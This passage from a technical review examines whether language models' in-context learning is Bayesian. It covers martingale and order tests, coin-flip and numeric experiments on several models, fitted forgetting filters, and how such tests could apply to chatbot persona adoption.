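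1. With probability 0.6 it invents heads, and its forecast rises to 4/6, or 0.67.
2. With probability 0.4 it invents tails, and its forecast falls to 3/6, or 0.5.
3. The average new forecast is 0.6·0.67 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.6, which is where it started.

The same holds after any n flips. If the forecast is p, it becomes [p(n + 2) + 1]/(n + 3) after heads and p(n + 2)/(n + 3) after tails. The average of these, weighted by p and 1 − p, is [p(n + 2) + p]/(n + 3), which equals p. Other priors change the formulas but not the result, because an invented flip gives no new information about the coin.

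A *squared-odds learner* counts flips in the same way but then squares the odds. After two heads and a tail, it gives odds of 9 to 4 instead of 3 to 2, a forecast of 0.69 for heads. If it then generates its own next flip, a head moves the forecast to 0.80 and a tail moves it to 0.50. The average, weighted by the learner's own probabilities for each flip, is 0.71. Its forecast therefore rises on average without any new data, a kind of drift that Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

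The order test and the martingale test detect different faults. The squared-odds learner passes the order test because its forecast depends only on the counts, but it fails the martingale test because its forecast drifts. The recency learner fails the order test but passes the martingale test, because the expected change in its forecast is zero when it samples from that forecast. For data with two outcomes, a learner that passes both tests at every length is exchangeable, and therefore Bayesian for some prior.

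### Results with self-generated series

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released between 2020 and 2023. They tested the models on flips of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, on numbers drawn from a bell curve with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, and on invented patient records in which a new disease affects 30% of patients without a fever and 70% of those with one.

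The prompt told the model that the data were independent draws from a single source, which settles the question of exchangeability. The model then continued the series, 200 times per setting for the coins and the numbers, and the researchers compared its continuations with those of a reference Bayesian. They made three checks:

- whether the average of the first half of a continuation matches the average of the second half
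- whether a generated value is related to the next value in the same way as to later ones
- whether the estimates from different continuations, whose spread measures the model's uncertainty, come closer together at the Bayesian rate as the prompt gets longer

They also allowed for models that are only roughly Bayesian. A 1% chance of a slip at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one slip over 100 steps, so they kept most continuations short and discarded outliers.

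For coin flips, continuations half as long as the observed series mostly stayed within the Bayesian 95% interval, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Continuations twice as long fell outside it more often. At ten times the length, which the researchers tried only on the open models, the forecasts drifted steadily towards 1.

The models did worse on numerical data. When the true mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 failed in another way, because its samples had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who is unsure of the mean must produce samples with a variance above 1, since that uncertainty adds to the draws' own variance of 1. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from Bayesian updating.

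The third check used a fair coin, on which all the models had more or less passed the other two checks. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, while the larger version of GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. An unusual prior doesn't explain GPT-3.5's results. It was overconfident after a few flips, which would require a strong prior close to the truth, but such a prior would also have kept it confident after more flips, and it wasn't.

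Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is fair for exact Bayesian inference, but the evidence is uneven. In the experiments where models produce numbers, each number takes several tokens to write, so failures may come partly from the difficulty of producing numbers at all. In the coin experiments, the results are good over short sequences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only instruction-tuned models tested. This matters for personas because nearly all the models behind the persona curves are also instruction-tuned.

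He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied a related test to newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4. A model gave an opinion on a forecasting question, a disputed value judgement or the fate of a conference paper, and then reasoned at length. A second model rated the first model's confidence before and after the reasoning. If the reasoning were Bayesian, the starting confidence would not predict the direction of the change, but the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. A Bayesian that started out too cautious would do the same, but it would also become more accurate, whereas He and colleagues found that the tendency went with lower accuracy. Their prompts contained no demonstrations, so the result bears only indirectly on how models learn from examples.

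### Coin flips supplied by the experimenter

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They studied small open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and read each forecast directly from the token probabilities. To find each model's prior, they asked for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of about 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the forecasts considerably, although a hundred still didn't make them fully accurate.

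To see how the models update, Gupta and colleagues wrote series of 100 flips in which the coin changes halfway, from 75% heads to 25%. A Bayesian who assumes a single fixed coin weighs all the flips equally and ends near 0.5. The models followed the change faster than that. The researchers described this with a filter that keeps a running count of heads, α, and of tails, β:

α ← γα + 1 if the flip is heads, otherwise γα

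β ← γβ + 1 if the flip is tails, otherwise γβ

The forecast is α/(α + β). (The α and γ here are unrelated to those in the persona formulas.) When γ = 1, the filter is ordinary Bayesian updating. When γ is lower, older flips count for less, and the total weight of all flips in a long series approaches 1/(1 − γ), which is effectively the length of the filter's memory.

| Model | Fitted γ | Memory in flips |
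|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| OLMoE-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |

Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight and attribute most deviations to poor priors rather than faulty updates. Their fitted values don't support this very well. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in most of the persona experiments, more than half the weight falls on the latest flip, and a flip five places further back counts about 2% as much. They also say that instruction tuning generally shortens the memory, but this holds for two of the three pairs in their table.

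However, a short memory needn't be a mistake here, because the coin did change, and a Bayesian who suspected a change would have discounted the old flips. Showing that forgetting is an error would require fitting γ on a coin that stays the same. The filter also shows what the martingale test can miss. Its expected change is zero for any γ, so it doesn't drift, but it depends on the order of the flips, and its uncertainty stops shrinking once the memory is full.

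This discount also differs from the one in the persona fits, which slows the shift by weakening the demonstrations but not the prior. Gupta's filter fades the prior along with the evidence, which speeds up the shift. The earlier learner, which starts at 0.01 and takes about ten matching answers to reach one half, would need about six with γ = 0.88 and three with γ = 0.47. If the same model forgets in this way on coins but adopts personas slowly, no single kind of discount describes both.

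*BayesBench* keeps the coin fixed and tests seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, over 100 flips. All the models learned something from the flips, since their forecasts for coins of different bias separated, more clearly in the larger models. But the small models' forecasts stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models often pushed theirs too far towards 0 or 1, as the squared-odds learner does, while the Bayesian forecast stayed near the coin's true bias. After 100 flips a mild prior has almost no influence, so it can't explain these errors. The smaller models also gave visibly different forecasts when the same flips arrived one per turn instead of all in one prompt.

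### "Approximately Bayesian"

One can reasonably reply that nobody expected a neural network to follow Bayes' rule exactly. Falck and colleagues treat small deviations as acceptable, and Gupta and colleagues claim only that the forecasts behave in a Bayesian way, not that the models are explicitly Bayesian. But without a limit on how large a deviation is acceptable, no result could count against this reply.

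In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) grant that a model whose forecast changes with the order of exchangeable examples can't be an exact Bayesian. They propose measuring the deviation by how much higher the model's NLL is than a Bayesian's. This extra loss is the sum of the part that remains if we average the model's forecasts over all orders and a penalty, never negative, for using a single order.

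Suppose a Bayesian's forecast is 0.7, and the model gives 0.8 when the examples come in one order and 0.6 when they come in the other. The model's average forecast equals the Bayesian's, so the first part is zero. But a forecast from a single order still has a log loss that is, on average, about 0.036 bits higher than the Bayesian's (a bit is 0.69 nats, the unit used for NLL elsewhere). The many-shot curves average over many random prompts, so this kind of error would not show up in them.

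After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per forecast relative to the Bayesian, and the 14B version lost 0.011. A Bayesian who has seen n flips loses about 1/(2n) natural-log units relative to someone who knows the coin's bias. By that measure, the 7B model with 256 flips forecasts roughly as well as a Bayesian with 32, and the 14B model roughly as well as a Bayesian with 50. The loss is negligible for many practical purposes, but it means the models leave most of the evidence unused.

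Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a non-Bayesian method that forecasts from the running frequency of each symbol. The models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially after few examples. Running frequency predicts poorly early on because it gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared. A second version fixes this by adding one to each count, but that makes it the exact Bayesian forecast for a uniform prior, so it can't serve as a non-Bayesian comparison. A learner that forgets older examples, like Gupta's filter, would be a better comparison.

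Several findings would count against the reply, and some of them are already in:

- **An error that survives averaging over orders.** Falck and colleagues reshuffled the observed examples for each continuation in their drift tests. The drift they found is therefore not noise from one unlucky order.
- **A gap that stays open as evidence grows.** Two Bayesians with different mild priors soon agree. After 256 flips, the uniform prior and the one that Chlon and colleagues use as their reference give forecasts less than 0.002 apart. Qwen2.5-7B was off by about 0.04 on average, so a slightly different prior isn't enough to explain it.
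- **A non-Bayesian rule that predicts the model better.** On coins that change, the forgetting filter already does, although a Bayesian who expects change could behave similarly.

A regression task in the same paper, where the model continues a series of number pairs, gives the reply more support. The gap between the model and the Bayesian shrank from 0.39 bits after 25 pairs to 0.13 after 100. So "approximately Bayesian" seems a fair description of some models on some simple tasks. But it depends on the size of the gap, so the claim has to be made separately for each task and prompt length.

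### Personas

Most of this evidence comes from coins and other synthetic data. The entries for personas are nearly empty.

| Condition | Coins and other synthetic data | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Order makes no difference | Chlon and colleagues; Xie and colleagues, on their artificial language | None known |
| No drift in self-generated series | Falck and colleagues | None known |
| Uncertainty shrinks at the right rate | Falck and colleagues | None known |
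| Contrary examples get the right weight | Gupta and colleagues; *BayesBench* | Only Berczi and colleagues, with contrary answers set against fine-tuning |

Neither Berczi and colleagues nor Sturgeon and colleagues varied the order or the proportion of matching and contrary answers on a questionnaire. Berczi and colleagues came closest, by giving contrary answers to a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, while Sturgeon and colleagues mixed facts about different characters.

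Researchers have no exact posterior over personas to compare a chatbot's behavior with, a limitation that *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* acknowledges. The order test and the martingale test don't need one.

The martingale property even gives an exact rule for contrary answers. Take a prompt with some demonstrations, then a further statement S and a final statement F. Let p be the probability of the persona's answer to S, and let f be its probability for F before S has an answer. Write f₊ for the probability for F after the persona's answer to S, and f₋ after the contrary answer. A Bayesian who treats the statements as exchangeable must satisfy

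f = p·f₊ + (1 − p)·f₋

If p and f are equal, a contrary answer must lower the forecast by p/(1 − p) times the amount that a matching answer raises it. The two changes are the same size when p is 0.5, and the decrease is nine times the increase when p is 0.9. In the two-persona example at the start, the probability of a matching answer after two shots is 0.28. A third matching answer raises it by 0.15 and a contrary one lowers it by 0.06, as the rule requires. An experimenter could check this relationship with four token probabilities per prompt.

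The belief dynamics formula itself breaks the rule. With a log prior of −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability after 16 matching answers is 0.50. One more matching answer would raise it to 0.53, but a contrary answer instead would lower it to 0.41. If a chatbot follows this formula when the answers are mixed, it isn't updating as a Bayesian, even if the formula fits well when they all agree.

Order effects differ between kinds of text, so we can't safely guess the outcome from other kinds. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models documents that disagreed about the answer to a question. Models were significantly less likely to abandon a belief when the documents confirming it came first, so early evidence counted for more, whereas in Gupta's coin experiment late evidence did. Although a Bayesian would ignore a mere copy, repeating a document still affected the models'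 decisions, but less when the documents were balanced.

*BayesBench* includes a task with a known answer that resembles persona inference, except that the model infers someone else's character instead of its own. The model reads up to 50 film ratings from a user of one of four types and must infer the type and forecast the user's next rating. Larger models came closer to the Bayesian posterior over types. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (the worst possible), the gap fell from 61 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 45 for the 70-billion-parameter one. But the gap for the rating forecast grew from 28 to 53 between the same two models.

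A Bayesian with a better posterior over types should make better forecasts. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Bayesian had each type's full distribution of ratings while the model had only the averages, but this disadvantage was the same for large and small models. Persona fits estimate the posterior from the probability of the next answer, which in this task would have been a poor guide to what the model had inferred.

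A mixed-answer experiment on a chatbot would also have to account for the role-play reading, in which the model infers what the user wants. Such a model may take a run of contrary answers as a change of mind, and would then be right to favour the latest ones. Falck and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by stating in the prompt that the draws were independent. A questionnaire experiment could similarly tell the model that one person gave all the answers in a single sitting and that the statements are in random order.
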